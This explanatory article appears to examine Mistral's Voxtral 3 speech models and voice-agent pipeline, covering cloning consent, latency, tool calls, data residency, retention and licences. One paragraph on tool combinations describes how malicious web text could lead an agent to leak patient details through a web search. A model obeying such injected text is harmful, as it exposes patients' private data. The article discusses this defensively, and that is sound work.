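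But Mistral's earlier results are a reason for caution. In March, Flash v2.5 beat ElevenLabs v3 on most automatic measures, but people preferred v3. One of those measures, UTMOS, is a network trained to predict how natural a recording will sound to listeners, and Mistral found that its scores were only weakly related to listeners' choices. A newer AI judge may be much better, but to show that, a company would have to ask people to judge some of the same recordings and report how often they agree with it. If the judge resembles the language models that ranked samples during training, it may also reward habits that the training encouraged.

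Mistral's launch tests also cover names and numbers read aloud. These are worth testing separately because a voice can say the wrong digit and still sound natural. Mistral used a transcription model to measure the March model's WER, but this method can misjudge names. A transcription model may write "Towcester" correctly after hearing it mispronounced, or mishear a name that the voice said correctly. A clinic can get a more reliable check by having someone listen to the voice read a hundred of the clinic's own names, drugs and reference numbers and count the mistakes.

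Independent evidence comes from listeners' votes. Artificial Analysis' *Voxtral TTS Quality Elo, Speed & Price Analysis* explains that visitors to the firm's Speech Arena compare recordings, and that their votes give each model an Elo rating, a score first used for chess players. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

The March model had a rating of 1,077 in June 2026. A model rated 1,177 would be expected to win 64% of comparisons against it. At launch, TTS 3 ranked 12th in public preference in each of two Artificial Analysis arenas.

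A model can rank 12th in an arena and still clearly beat one named competitor, because the arena ranks it against all the others, while Mistral's cloning test had a single opponent. The listeners and texts also differ. Mistral asked native speakers to judge emotional sentences, while arena visitors come from anywhere and may prefer a clear, pleasant voice to an accurate regional accent. An arena for preset voices also doesn't measure how well a model clones a voice. A publisher choosing a narrator could start with the arena ranking, but a company that wants to clone its spokesperson's voice should run a blind test with people who know it.

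### Cloning from a short clip and from half an hour

According to LiveKit's guide, TTS 3 can clone a voice from a clip of 3 to 25 seconds. The March model does this kind of cloning without further training, so a developer can use a different voice in the next request. Its codec turns the clip into tokens, which go before the text, and the decoder continues in the same voice. A ten-second clip becomes 125 frames.

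A short clip can't contain everything about how a person speaks. If a receptionist reads a calm greeting for ten seconds, the model copies her accent and pitch but has to infer how she sounds when she laughs or apologises. It also copies her mood in the recording, so the choice of clip matters almost as much as its length.

A cloned voice can also speak languages that its owner doesn't. In VentureBeat's *Mistral AI just released a text-to-speech model it says beats ElevenLabs*, Pierre Stock of Mistral says he can give the March model ten seconds of his French-accented voice and get German speech that keeps his accent. According to Mistral's guide, a French clip with English text produces English with a French accent, and Mistral recommends a clip in the same language as the text for the best results. The accent could make a founder's message to German customers more personal, but a company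 might prefer a voice recorded in English for an English helpline.

Pro Voice, Mistral's service for closer voice copies, uses 30 minutes of audio, while LiveKit allows clips of at most 25 seconds. According to Le Recul, Pro Voice reproduces a person's timbre, emotional range and way of speaking in all supported languages. Half an hour can include questions, jokes, bad news and long explanations, giving the model examples of speech that it would have to infer from a short clip.

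*Audio Voices*, Mistral's API reference for managing voices, lists two kinds of clone, `ivc` and `pvc`, which probably stand for instant and professional voice cloning. Mistral may train part of the model on the longer recording, because putting half an hour of audio in front of the text would add 22,500 frames. The short clip may well be enough for a clinic's phone line, where most replies last a few seconds. An audiobook narrator has more to gain from Pro Voice, because listeners have hours to notice repetitive delivery.

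### Consent and impersonation

The same abilities make it easier to impersonate someone. Many voicemail greetings are longer than the three seconds of audio needed to clone a voice. A caller with a clone of a director's voice could ask the accounts department for an urgent payment, and a voice agent could answer the accountant's questions. People often recognise colleagues and relatives on the phone by voice alone, which becomes riskier as clones become more faithful. Calling back on a known number is safer before making a payment or changing a password.

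Mistral's *Voices*, part of the documentation for the March model, says customers may not impersonate others or clone a voice without explicit consent. It also forbids fraud and deception. Mistral disclaims liability for customers who break these rules, and customers accept the terms by using the model.

The API leaves customers to make sure that speakers have consented. In the November 2026 reference, a request to create a voice can include a recording, a name, a description and up to 16 languages. Only the name is compulsory, and there is no field for proof that the speaker agreed. A request with a stolen voicemail greeting therefore looks the same as one with a recording that an actor made for the purpose. Mistral may check accounts in other ways, and its service for the March model rejected some texts through content moderation. But moderation looks for harmful wording, which a fraudulent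 message such as "Please pay this invoice today" doesn't contain.

A stronger check would be to have the speaker read a random sentence aloud and compare that recording with the sample. Someone with only an old voicemail greeting would find this harder to pass, though they might produce the sentence with another cloning program. The check would also add work for honest customers, who may have consent from an actor who is no longer available to record. A clinic that clones its receptionist's voice should in any case get her written agreement, including on what happens to the voice if she leaves. The clinic can delete the voice through the API.

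Downloadable weights make such checks much harder to enforce. The weights Mistral published in March came with 20 preset voices, according to Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, and vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* explains how to generate speech with them. Mistral offered cloning from new recordings through its API but left it out of the public weights. The design makes it fairly easy to separate the two, because a preset can be supplied as ready-made data, while a new recording must first pass through the codec's encoder.

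The risk of impersonation is a likely reason for the decision. Mistral can close the account of an API customer who clones voices without permission, but it can't take back a model that someone has downloaded. Keeping cloning on its own servers also gave Mistral something to sell that the free download lacked, so safety may not have been the only reason.

Mistral's bans on impersonation and cloning without consent also apply to companies that run its audio products on their own servers under a contract. Mistral knows who these customers are and can enforce the contract, but if the recordings never leave a customer's servers, it has little chance of noticing a clone that breaks the rules.

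## How the SDK runs a conversation

Mistral's voice agent SDK passes text from Realtime 3 to a language model and from that model to TTS 3, which developers previously had to do themselves. In Mistral's *Designing a speech-to-speech assistant*, a tutorial for the earlier models, the user presses the right Shift key to stop recording. The program then saves a sound file, requests a transcript and sends the text to Mistral Small. That works for a demonstration at a desk but not for a phone call, where the agent has to keep listening, detect when the caller has finished and stop talking if the caller interrupts.

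Mistral's *Changelog* (2026) describes the new service, Voice Agents, as a managed pipeline that covers everything from microphone capture to playback. Mistral runs the pipeline, and the developer's program opens a session, connects the audio and executes any custom tools.

### Starting a session

Mistral's code sample needs only an API key, settings for the language model, voice and instructions, and an `audioInterface`, which determines where the sound comes from and where it goes. The default interface uses the computer's microphone and speakers, but developers can write their own to send and receive raw audio, for example through an intercom at a hospital entrance. While the session is open, the sample prints each piece of the transcript, labeled by speaker.

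The sample has no setting for the transcription model. Its language model, `mistral-small-latest`, is easy to change. Names that end in "latest" can point to a different model after a new release, so a clinic that has tested its agent with Mistral Small 4 may prefer that model's dated name, `mistral-small-2603`, to avoid unexpected changes in the agent's behavior. Mistral says developers can also save numbered versions of an agent's configuration and start sessions from them. If new instructions make the agent worse at booking appointments, the clinic can go back to the old ones.

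Developers who want more control can build the agent with LiveKit's own software and use Mistral's models through a plugin. They can then choose separate models for listening, replying and speaking, including models from different companies. An example in LiveKit's plugin description uses Mistral Large with reasoning turned off and limits each reply to 150 tokens. Both settings suit a phone call, because the model starts its answer sooner without reasoning, and 150 tokens is already more than half a minute of speech.

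### Connecting a browser or a phone

Mistral's SDK builds on software from LiveKit, which makes an open-source framework and a cloud platform for live audio, video and data. This software moves the sound between caller and agent, keeps the streams synchronised and manages the session. Each conversation takes place in a "room", which the caller and the agent join as participants. A LiveKit warning about a closed data channel can appear when a session opens or closes, and Mistral tells developers to ignore it.

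A caller who clicks a button on the clinic's website connects through WebRTC (web real-time communication), a set of standards that browsers already support. WebRTC suits conversation because it normally drops any piece of sound that arrives too late. Losing a fiftieth of a second of sound is barely noticeable, but waiting for it would delay the whole reply.

Visitors can read a web page's code, including any secret key in it, so Mistral offers a "server-assisted" session for browsers. The clinic's server presumably uses the key to open the session and gives the browser only temporary access.

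A phone call arrives through SIP (session initiation protocol), a standard for setting up calls over the internet. The clinic rents a SIP trunk, a connection from a phone company that carries calls from an ordinary number to the agent's software. In LiveKit, a rule sends each incoming call to a new room, which the agent joins. The caller is a special kind of participant, so the agent's code hardly changes. Mistral can also send the clinic's software a signed message when a call starts, ends or fails, so the clinic could call back someone whose call dropped.

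Sound quality differs much more between phone and browser than the code does. Picovoice's *Telephony and Real-Time Transport for Voice Agents* explains that ordinary phone audio has 8,000 samples a second, while WebRTC can carry 48,000. TTS 3 produces 24,000 samples a second, so two thirds of them are lost on an ordinary phone call. The caller's voice also loses detail before it reaches Realtime 3. A clinic that chooses a voice or tests transcription in a browser should repeat the test by phone.

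Phones have the advantage of a keypad. LiveKit supports the tones its keys produce, so a caller could type a reference number instead of saying it. Before relying on this, a developer should check that Mistral's SDK passes the tones to the agent.

### Béatrice's call, from question to booking

The table follows Mistral's scripted launch call from the point where the agent has asked Béatrice for her reference number:

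| Component at work | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Realtime 3 | Béatrice's voice | "4402... sorry, 4420 1187", and a signal that her turn has ended |
| Language model | The text of the conversation so far | `get_referral(ref="4420 1187")` |
| Clinic's software | The tool call | The letter, in French |
| Language model | The letter, added to the conversation | An English explanation and an offer of Tuesday at 5:45 pm |
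| TTS 3 | The text of the reply | Speech |
| Realtime 3 | Béatrice's voice | "Yes, please", and another end-of-turn signal |
| Language model | The conversation, including the offer | `book_appointment(slot="Nov 3 17:45")` |
| Clinic's software | The tool call | "confirmed" |
| Language model, then TTS 3 | The confirmation | A spoken reply telling her what to bring |

Realtime 3 should transcribe both versions of the number, because Béatrice said both. The language model then has to infer that "sorry" cancels "4402". It needs the earlier conversation again at the end, to connect "Yes, please" to the offer before it. Mistral Small 4 has a context window of 256,000 tokens, far more than a phone call needs.

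The script also leaves out steps that a working agent would need. The agent offers "the next slot", but neither tool call looks up free appointments. Unless the clinic supplies the calendar in some other way, the language model may invent a plausible time. The agent also promises to text Béatrice the details in English, but the script shows no tool call that sends a message. A language model can produce such a promise because it sounds like what a helpful receptionist would say. The clinic needs either a tool for each of these actions or instructions that forbid the agent from offering them.

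The agent also says "Tuesday" aloud but books 3 November, two weeks after the launch. If the call took place on launch day, Béatrice might turn up a week early. Saying "Tuesday the third of November" would take another second and remove the doubt. The developer has to give the language model today's date so that it can convert between weekdays and dates.

The letter is also ambiguous about who Dr Martin is. It is a request for a dermatological opinion that mentions the hydrocortisone cream and ends with "Dr Martin, Clinique du Parc". The agent tells Béatrice that Dr Martin is the dermatologist, but a name at the end of a letter is usually the signature, which would make Dr Martin the referring doctor. The clinic's software could prevent this mistake by returning the sender and the recipient in separate, labelled fields. Neither perfect transcription nor a better voice would prevent it.

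### What happens after a misheard digit

If Realtime 3 transcribes the number 4420 1187 as 4420 1181, the language model can't detect the error because both numbers are equally plausible, so it makes a valid tool call for the wrong letter.

The result depends on how the clinic assigns its numbers. If 50,000 letters have random numbers out of the 100 million possible eight-digit numbers, a wrong number has about a one in 2,000 chance of matching another letter. The search will almost certainly find nothing, and the agent can ask again. If the clinic numbers its letters in sequence, 4420 1181 is probably another letter from about the same time. The agent would then read another patient's medical details aloud and might book the appointment on that patient's file.

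The letter in the script has no name or date of birth, so the language model couldn't check whether it belonged to Béatrice. The only clue is that the letter uses "ce patient", the masculine form, where a letter about a woman would normally have "cette patiente".

Errors in long numbers are common even when each digit is usually right. If the model gets 99% of digits right and the errors are independent, it gets an eight-digit number right in about 92% of calls (0.99⁸) and wrong in about one call in thirteen.

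Reading the number back lets the caller correct it. The clinic can also add a check digit, an extra digit calculated from the others, which lets the software detect any single wrong digit. For medical records, the clinic's software should also ask for a date of birth and compare it with the file before releasing the letter. This check should be in the software rather than the agent's instructions, because a language model can fail to follow an instruction.

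### Declaring a tool

Before the language model can call a tool, it needs a description of it. In Mistral's *Function Calling*, a guide for its general agents, developers define each function with a JSON schema, a structured list of the values that the function accepts. A schema for the clinic's first tool could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_referral",
  "description": "Fetch a referral letter after the caller confirms its number.",
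  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "ref": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4} [0-9]{4}$"}
    },
    "required": ["ref"]
  }
}
```

The language model uses the description to decide when to call the tool. The pattern requires two groups of four digits, so the clinic's software can reject a call that contains all twelve digits Béatrice said. But a schema can't check whether a number is the one the caller meant, so the software would accept "4402 1187", which a model might produce by attaching the second half of the corrected number to her false start.

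Mistral lists four kinds of tool for voice agents: web search, document libraries, connectors and the developer's own functions. A connector gives access to an outside service, such as Google Calendar. The developer's functions run on the client side, inside the company's own program. The clinic therefore doesn't have to give Mistral access to its patient database, but the letter the function returns still goes to the language model as text.

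Some combinations of tools are risky. If an agent can read patient files and search the web, malicious text on a web page could make the language model include private details in its next search. Mistral's documentation for its text-based agents includes a recipe that turns off web search once the agent has read private data. A clinic's phone agent probably doesn't need web search.

Tools that change something need more protection than tools that only read. In the script, Béatrice's "Yes, please" authorises the booking, but the language model decides whether she agreed. The clinic's software can reduce the risk of error by accepting only slots that its calendar tool returned earlier in the call. If the language model invents a slot, the booking fails instead of creating an appointment that no doctor knows about.

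### When the caller interrupts

Callers interrupt to correct a mistake or because they have heard enough. To detect an interruption, the software has to keep sending the caller's audio to the transcription model while the agent is speaking. Cloudflare's voice agent software, a comparable pipeline, cancels the current reply when the user speaks during playback. Mistral's quickstart for voice agents covers interruptions.

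To stop the agent completely, the software has to silence the speaker immediately, discard any speech waiting to play, and stop both TTS 3 and the language model, which may already be several sentences ahead. If it stops only the models, the agent will keep talking until the stored audio runs out.

The software then has to correct its record of the conversation. Suppose the language model writes "The next slot is Tuesday at 5:45 pm. Shall I book it?" and Béatrice says "Yes, Tuesday's fine" just after hearing "Tuesday". If the record contains the whole sentence, the model will proceed as if she had accepted 5:45 pm, although she never heard the time. If the software ends the record at the last word played, the record will show that she hasn't heard the time, and the model can tell her.

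Stopping the agent's voice doesn't undo an action it has started. If Béatrice says "Wait, not Tuesday" while the booking is under way, the clinic's software may confirm it anyway. The agent then needs a tool for cancelling appointments, and it has to check whether the booking was confirmed before it offers another day.

Callers often cough, or say "mm-hm" to show that they are listening, without meaning to interrupt. An agent that stops each time is tiring to talk to, but one that waits for several clear words will talk over a caller who is trying to correct it. Realtime 3's start threshold, a turn-detection setting, affects this balance. The agent can also interrupt itself when its own voice comes back through the caller's microphone, especially on speakerphone. Browsers can usually remove this echo, so a browser test may miss the problem, and testing by phone matters here too.

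### How long the caller waits

Mistral promises "low-latency, human-like interactions" in its launch summary. Picovoice cites a 2009 study by Stivers and colleagues, who found a median gap between speakers of about 200 milliseconds across ten languages. People can reply this quickly because they start planning an answer before the other person has finished.

A pipeline's reply time is the sum of several delays. The table estimates them for a turn without a tool call, from the caller's last sound to the first sound of the reply:

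| Stage | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the end of the turn and completing the transcript | 400 ms | 600 ms | 1,500 ms |
| Starting the written reply | 300 ms | 400 ms | 400 ms |
| Starting the speech | 70 ms | 240 ms | 800 ms |
| Network and playback | 100 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms |
| Total | 870 ms | 1,340 ms | 2,900 ms |

The fast and slow figures for the end of the turn are the minimum silence and the timeout in LiveKit's example settings. The middle figure assumes that Realtime 3 outputs words on the same schedule as Mistral's February model. On that schedule, with the delay set to 480 milliseconds, a short last word such as "please" appears about 600 milliseconds after the caller has said it. The transcription delay and the silence overlap, so only the longer of the two counts.

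The language model times are assumptions. Mistral Small 4 may be faster or slower, depending on server load and how much text it has to process. The middle and slow cases allow time for a short first sentence, as in the default mode of LiveKit's plugin, and the fast case assumes realtime mode.

The table's speech figures come from other models, so TTS 3 could change the totals in either direction. The fast figure is for Mistral's March model on a chip with no other users, and the slow figure is for the same model through Mistral's API. The 240 in the middle column comes from Hugging Face's *The Voice Agent Latency Playbook*, which measured an agent with a different speech model, Pocket TTS. One developer who used the March model in a LiveKit agent waited even longer, about 1,230 milliseconds, according to the forum post *Voxtral TTS API 1,230ms TTFB in real-time voice agent pipeline*.

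The network times are assumptions as well. Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* explains that the phone network and the internet both delay sound, as does each transfer of data between services. Software adds more delay by briefly buffering incoming sound so that late pieces don't leave gaps. Phone calls therefore usually have longer delays than browser calls.

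On these figures, the agent can reply in under a second only if every stage goes well. The middle estimate is about a third of a second too slow. Even the fast case takes more than four times as long as a typical human reply, and better models alone would not close that gap, because the agent spends 400 milliseconds waiting for silence.

An advertised reply time depends on when the clock starts. If a company starts it when the software decides that the turn has ended, the middle case drops from 1,340 to 740 milliseconds, or to 640 if the company also leaves out network delay. The caller's wait doesn't change. A buyer can measure the actual wait by recording a call at the caller's end and timing the silence.

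Developers can save time by having the language model start writing when Realtime 3 gives its early signal that the turn may be over. This helps most when the minimum silence is long. For example, if the minimum is 1,000 milliseconds when the agent has asked for a reference number, and the transcript is complete after 600, the language model can start 400 milliseconds early. With a minimum of 400, the turn could end before the last word is in the transcript, so starting early would save no time.

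### Covering a slow tool call

A tool call takes longer because the language model runs twice, once to write the call and once to use the result. Using the middle estimates, and assuming the model needs 500 milliseconds to write `get_referral(ref="4420 1187")`, Béatrice waits 1,840 milliseconds even if the clinic's database answers instantly. If the database takes 1,500 milliseconds, she waits 3,340, long enough to wonder whether the call has dropped.

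Mistral's voice agent tools include "fillers", short phrases such as "One moment, I'm looking for your letter" that the agent says in the meantime. With the middle estimates, the filler would begin after 1,340 milliseconds. A two-second filler would end just as the real answer is ready. Hugging Face recommends spoken acknowledgments or background sound for the same purpose. A recording can start sooner because neither the language model nor the speech model has to produce it.

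A filler makes the wait easier to bear but doesn't make the tool any faster. It also mustn't claim a result before the tool returns one, so the agent can say "I'm looking for your letter" during the search, but not "I've found your letter." If the database often takes ten seconds, the clinic would do better to speed up the search or offer to call back.

Faster transcription or speech won't help much in such a case, so developers need to measure each stage before they change anything. Hugging Face did this for 36 turns across five conversations, and advises developers to fix whichever stage contributes most to the slowest 5% of replies. In a sample of 36 turns, that 5% is only about two replies, so a clinic would need several hundred turns from its own calls to find out which stage usually causes the delay.

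### Pipeline or speech-to-speech

ElevenLabs began rolling out Eleven Realtime, its speech-to-speech alternative, on 19 October, the day before Mistral released Voxtral 3. According to Releasebot's *Eleven Labs Release Notes*, all customers can now use both versions, v1 Mini and v1 Max, for voice agents.

Speech-to-speech models have a speed advantage because they don't have to finish a transcript before they start reasoning, or a written sentence before they start speaking. In the middle estimate above, passing text between stages could account for several hundred milliseconds. But a speech-to-speech agent still has to detect whether the caller has finished speaking, and a slow patient database delays it just as much. Callers may hardly notice the difference on calls that consist mostly of lookups.

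The model also receives the caller's tone, which a transcript leaves out. If Béatrice says "Yes, please" slowly and doubtfully because she isn't sure she can leave work in time, a speech-to-speech model could detect the hesitation and offer another day. Tone matters even more for a crisis line or a language tutor, where much of what the agent has to respond to is how people speak.

Pipelines have often had an advantage in reasoning because they can use any language model, but that advantage is shrinking. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (May 2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2 as the company's first voice model with "GPT-5-class reasoning". Developers with a pipeline could have used GPT-5 itself nine months earlier, when it came out. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* explains that developers can set how much GPT-Realtime-2 reasons, with more reasoning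 making it slower. More reasoning also takes more time in a pipeline.

The forum post about Mistral's slow March model shows why replaceable parts are useful. In the same LiveKit agent, the developer measured delays of 40 to 90 milliseconds for a speech model from Cartesia and about 250 for one from Smallest.ai, compared with 1,230 for Mistral's. Replacing Mistral's speech model would save about a second per reply without changing the transcription, the language model or the tools. LiveKit's software gives developers the most freedom to swap parts because it can combine suppliers, though sending data between several companies' servers may cancel out some of the time saved.

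Speech-to-speech models are also becoming easier to replace. Releasebot reports that developers can connect software written for OpenAI's Realtime service to Eleven Realtime. A company can therefore try another supplier without rewriting its agent, although it can't combine one supplier's voice with another's reasoning.

A pipeline's transcripts are also better evidence when something goes wrong, because they are the text the language model received. A speech-to-speech agent can keep a transcript, but a separate transcription model usually writes it. If that transcript has 1187 and the agent looked up 1181, the clinic can't tell whether the agent misheard the number or made a mistake later. In a pipeline, software can also change the text between stages. Cloudflare provides hooks for this, and a clinic could use one to remove a card number before it reaches the language model, or to spell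 out a reference number digit by digit before the agent reads it aloud.

Both designs can call tools, and in both the company's software can check a tool call before running it. With the pipeline, developers can also inspect and correct the words that led to the call. That is probably worth a slightly longer wait for a clinic that handles reference numbers and medical records. A company that wants an agent for casual conversation has less to check and would benefit more from speed and tone.

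### Testing the agent as a whole

Mistral's launch charts and Artificial Analysis' rankings measure transcription and speech separately. A good score for each model doesn't show how often an agent completes a task, because a call can fail at any stage.

Suppose Béatrice's call has five steps that must all go right. The agent gets the number right in 95% of calls, chooses the right version of it in 98%, reads the letter correctly in 98%, offers a real appointment in 98%, and books the one she accepted in 99%. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the agent completes this share of calls:

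0.95 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89

About one call in nine fails, even though each step fails at most one time in twenty. If the agent reads the number back and callers catch nine out of ten mistakes, the agent gets the number right 99.5% of the time instead of 95%, and about 93% of calls succeed instead of 89%. A small change to the conversation can therefore help more than a slightly better transcription model.

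Testing the whole agent requires a database that it can change and callers who have a goal. The callers can be people or language models with synthetic voices. One caller might ask for the earliest appointment after 5 pm and correct a digit halfway through giving a number. When the call ends, the tester compares the database with the correct result. The agent passes only if it booked the right appointment for the right patient and changed nothing else, regardless of what it told the caller.

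The tester should repeat each call, because language models can respond differently to the same call. An agent that succeeds 89% of the time has about a 63% chance of getting the same call right four times in a row. Repeating the calls with background noise, different accents or interruptions would show which causes the most failures.

Hugging Face timed a working agent from end to end over 36 turns but didn't measure whether it completed tasks. The agent used Pocket TTS instead of TTS 3, so the results don't apply directly to Voxtral 3.

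To compare Mistral's pipeline with Eleven Realtime fairly, testers should give both agents the same callers, tools and instructions, and report completed tasks alongside waiting times. They should also count serious errors separately. An agent that can't find a letter and transfers the caller to a receptionist delays her by a few minutes, but if an agent reads her someone else's letter, the clinic has disclosed a patient's medical details, even if the agent then books the correct appointment.

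## Hosting, licences, data retention and price

In its launch summary, Mistral offers Voxtral 3 through an "EU-hosted API or self-deployment" and says this ensures data sovereignty. Whether a clinic's calls stay in Europe depends on where its program sends requests, and the clinic needs separate approval to ensure that no recordings are kept. It also needs a contract with Mistral to run the models itself, so it may not be able to switch to self-deployment after a dispute with the company.

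### Where Mistral processes the audio

Mistral's API has three endpoints, the addresses to which a program can send its requests. Mistral's *Regional inference*, a guide from August 2026, gives these locations and prices:

| Endpoint | Where the models run | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Global (the default) | No committed location | List price |
| EU | Several data centres in EU and EFTA countries | 1.1 times list price |
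| US | Several data centres in the United States | 1.1 times list price |

Programs use the global endpoint unless they name a region. The first transcription example in Mistral's audio documentation doesn't name one, so a developer who copies it unchanged could send recordings of patients to servers in any region. In Mistral's general SDK, setting `server="eu"` selects the EU endpoint instead.

The EFTA countries are Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, so even the EU endpoint may process a call outside the EU. European data protection law generally allows this, but a hospital whose contracts specify "within the European Union" should check the wording.

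It is unclear which prices the 10% surcharge applies to. Mistral's guide applies it to tokens but, as KIberblick points out, doesn't mention the per-minute prices of transcription. If Mistral also adds it to voice agents, a ten-minute call would cost 44 cents instead of 40.

A regional endpoint determines where the models run, but some data can still leave the region. Mistral says its systems elsewhere may handle data including API keys, billing, access management and usage analytics. Its August announcement of the regional endpoints, *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026), also allows for "limited, safeguarded transfers" to sub-processors, the outside firms that handle data on Mistral's behalf. A call also passes through the clinic's phone company and LiveKit's software, and Mistral's endpoint doesn't control where those run.

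The larger uncertainty is whether the complete voice agent can run at the EU endpoint. Le Recul reports that the four speech models are available on European, American and global endpoints. But according to the August guide, regional processing excludes Mistral's general agents, batch jobs and stored files, and the only tools it supports are the developer's own functions. The regional guarantee doesn't apply to a program that depends on anything else. The clinic's `get_referral` function would therefore be fine, but web search or a document library hosted by Mistral would not.

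Mistral's managed service, Voice Agents, came out two months after that guide. It can store an agent's configuration, as the excluded general agents can, so a buyer shouldn't assume that the guarantee covers it. KIberblick recommends asking the EU endpoint for a list of the models it serves, but that list won't show whether the guarantee covers Voice Agents, so the clinic needs a written answer from Mistral.

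Mistral suggests logging the endpoint, model and time of every request as proof for an auditor. The log shows where the clinic sent each request, but the auditor still has to rely on Mistral's contract for where Mistral processed it.

An undated answer in Mistral's help centre says only that its servers are in Sweden. The endpoint guide is more specific and names several countries, so it is the better basis for a decision.

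### How long Mistral keeps the data

Mistral keeps API inputs and outputs for 30 days by default to detect abuse, according to KIberblick, which cites the company's privacy policy. This also applies to the EU endpoint. For Béatrice's call, the data would include her voice and her referral letter, so details of her treatment could stay on Mistral's servers for a month.

Customers can ask for zero data retention, under which Mistral stores inputs and outputs only as long as it needs to produce a response. According to Mistral's *Zero data retention*, customers must give a legitimate reason, and Mistral may approve or refuse the request. The arrangement covers the transcription and speech generation endpoints, so it seems to suit a clinic's needs.

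However, zero retention excludes models in public preview, and all four Voxtral 3 models launched in public preview. Even a clinic with an approved request therefore couldn't have had zero retention for Voxtral 3 at launch. The exclusion was still in Mistral's rules on 21 November 2026. Mistral says in the launch announcement that customers can control whether it retains any audio, but on the hosted API they didn't have that control for the Voxtral 3 models.

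Mistral offers zero retention only for self-contained requests, such as transcribing a file. It excludes services that need to retain data, including its general agents and stored conversations, and doesn't list Voice Agents among the supported endpoints. So even when the speech models leave preview, a clinic may be able to get zero retention for each model separately but not for the managed voice agent that combines them.

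Opting out of training stops Mistral from using a customer's data to improve its models, but Mistral can still store that data for 30 days. If a developer sends records of an agent's behaviour to Mistral's monitoring tool, the tool stores them even under zero retention, until an administrator turns it off.

Legal responsibility for the recordings stays largely with the clinic. KIberblick advises companies to get consent from everyone in a recorded meeting and to have their data protection officer review the processing agreement, which Mistral includes in its terms. The clinic also needs a deletion date for its own copies, because zero retention at Mistral does not remove transcripts from the clinic's log files, where they could stay for years.

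### What public preview means for a customer

Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* describes public preview as a stage for launches that aren't final yet. The price is the same as for a finished model, but the customer gets less protection:

| | Public preview | General availability |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model without notice | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Notice before Mistral retires it | 1 month | 6 months |
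| Zero data retention | Not available | On approved request |

Mistral doesn't promise that a preview model will ever reach general availability. For a clinic, the most awkward thing about preview models is that they can change without notice. A clinic might test the model on 200 of its own recordings in November, find that it gets drug names right, and then be using a slightly different model in January under the same name, `voxtral-mini-transcribe-3-0`. Choosing the full version name protects against unexpected changes in a finished model, but not in a preview. KIberblick suggests keeping ten to twenty typical recordings with hand-corrected transcripts. A clinic could rerun the model on these every week.

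Mistral deprecated Mini Transcribe 2 on 31 October and advised customers to switch to Mini Transcribe 3. Its policy lets it deprecate a model as soon as a replacement exists, even one in preview. Switching would have ended a company's zero data retention if Mini Transcribe 3 was still in preview. A company that wants to keep zero retention can wait if Mini Transcribe 2 counts as generally available, because six months' notice would keep that model running until at least the end of April 2027.

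The preview may have ended for some models. Under Mistral's naming rules, only generally available models can have a short name without the final `-0`. Mistral used `voxtral-mini-transcribe-3` in its audio documentation on 24 November, and was also using `voxtral-mini-transcribe-realtime-3` by 5 December.

This is weak evidence, because Mistral doesn't always follow its own rule. In its changelog for 6 October, Mistral introduced the language model Mistral Large 4 under the short name `mistral-large-4` while describing it as in public preview. In July, it gave a document-reading model a short name six weeks before declaring it generally available. Until Voxtral 3's own page or a contract states that it is generally available, a customer should plan as if it were still in preview.

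### Running the models on a company's own servers

If the models run inside the hospital, the audio doesn't have to leave it, which removes the questions about endpoints and retention. Mistral's announcement says this option is available today, but a company can't just download the models. It has to contact Mistral's sales team, as Le Recul and KIberblick both note. TrustList says the arrangement covers a company's own premises or a private cloud. The public price list has no price for it.

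The hardware needed to run the agent depends mostly on the language model. Each parameter in a model usually takes up two bytes, so Mini Transcribe 3, which has 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 gigabytes of memory and fits on a good desktop graphics card. The language model, Mistral Small 4, has 119 billion parameters and needs about 238 gigabytes. An NVIDIA H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so the agent needs either two of them or a compressed version of the model, which may be less accurate.

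If two such chips rent for $6 an hour together, the clinic would need to average two and a half simultaneous calls, day and night, before its own servers became cheaper than Mistral's hosted agent, which costs $2.40 per hour of conversation. This comparison excludes Mistral's licence fee and the cost of staff to run the system. Few clinics have that many calls, so for most of them the reason to self-deploy would be privacy.

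A contract also gives the company less independence than a download would, because it covers the models only on the negotiated terms and for as long as the agreement lasts. If Mistral raises the price at renewal or stops supporting the model, the company may have to pay more or switch to another model, even though the software runs on its own servers.

### How the licences changed

Earlier generations of Voxtral included at least one model that anyone could download:

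| Release | Model | Licence | Downloadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Voxtral Small and Mini | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| February 2026 | Voxtral Realtime | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| February 2026 | Mini Transcribe 2 | No public licence for the weights | No |
| March 2026 | Voxtral TTS | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Yes |
| October 2026 | All four Voxtral 3 models | No public licence for the weights | No |

Mistral released the July 2025 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to The Decoder's *Mistral unveils Voxtral, an open source speech model with lower costs*, and used the same licence for Realtime in February 2026. This permissive licence lets a company use a model commercially, change it and sell products based on it, as long as it passes on the licence and certain notices.

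CC BY-NC 4.0 is much narrower. It allows people to share and adapt a work if they credit its source, but not for commercial purposes. Mistral explains on Hugging Face that the March speech model inherits this licence from the reference voices that come with it. A researcher can therefore experiment with Voxtral TTS freely, but a private clinic that wants it on its phone line needs Mistral's API or a separate agreement.

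Mistral began making its Voxtral models less open before October, and Voxtral 3 continues that trend. When Voxtral Transcribe 2 came out in February, the programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog that only one of its two models had open weights. That model was Realtime, an 8.87-gigabyte download. Mini Transcribe 2, for recordings, was available only through the API. The speech model released in March had a non-commercial licence, and its download did not include voice cloning.

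Developers can still build a voice agent entirely from downloadable Mistral models by using older ones. February's Realtime can transcribe speech, and Mistral Small 4, which Mistral's *Pricing* lists as Apache 2.0, can handle the reasoning. Both models' licences allow commercial use. The March model can generate speech, but its licence allows only non-commercial use, so a business would need another company's text-to-speech model. The agent would also lack Realtime 3's turn detection and support for most of its languages.

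### The argument over closed weights

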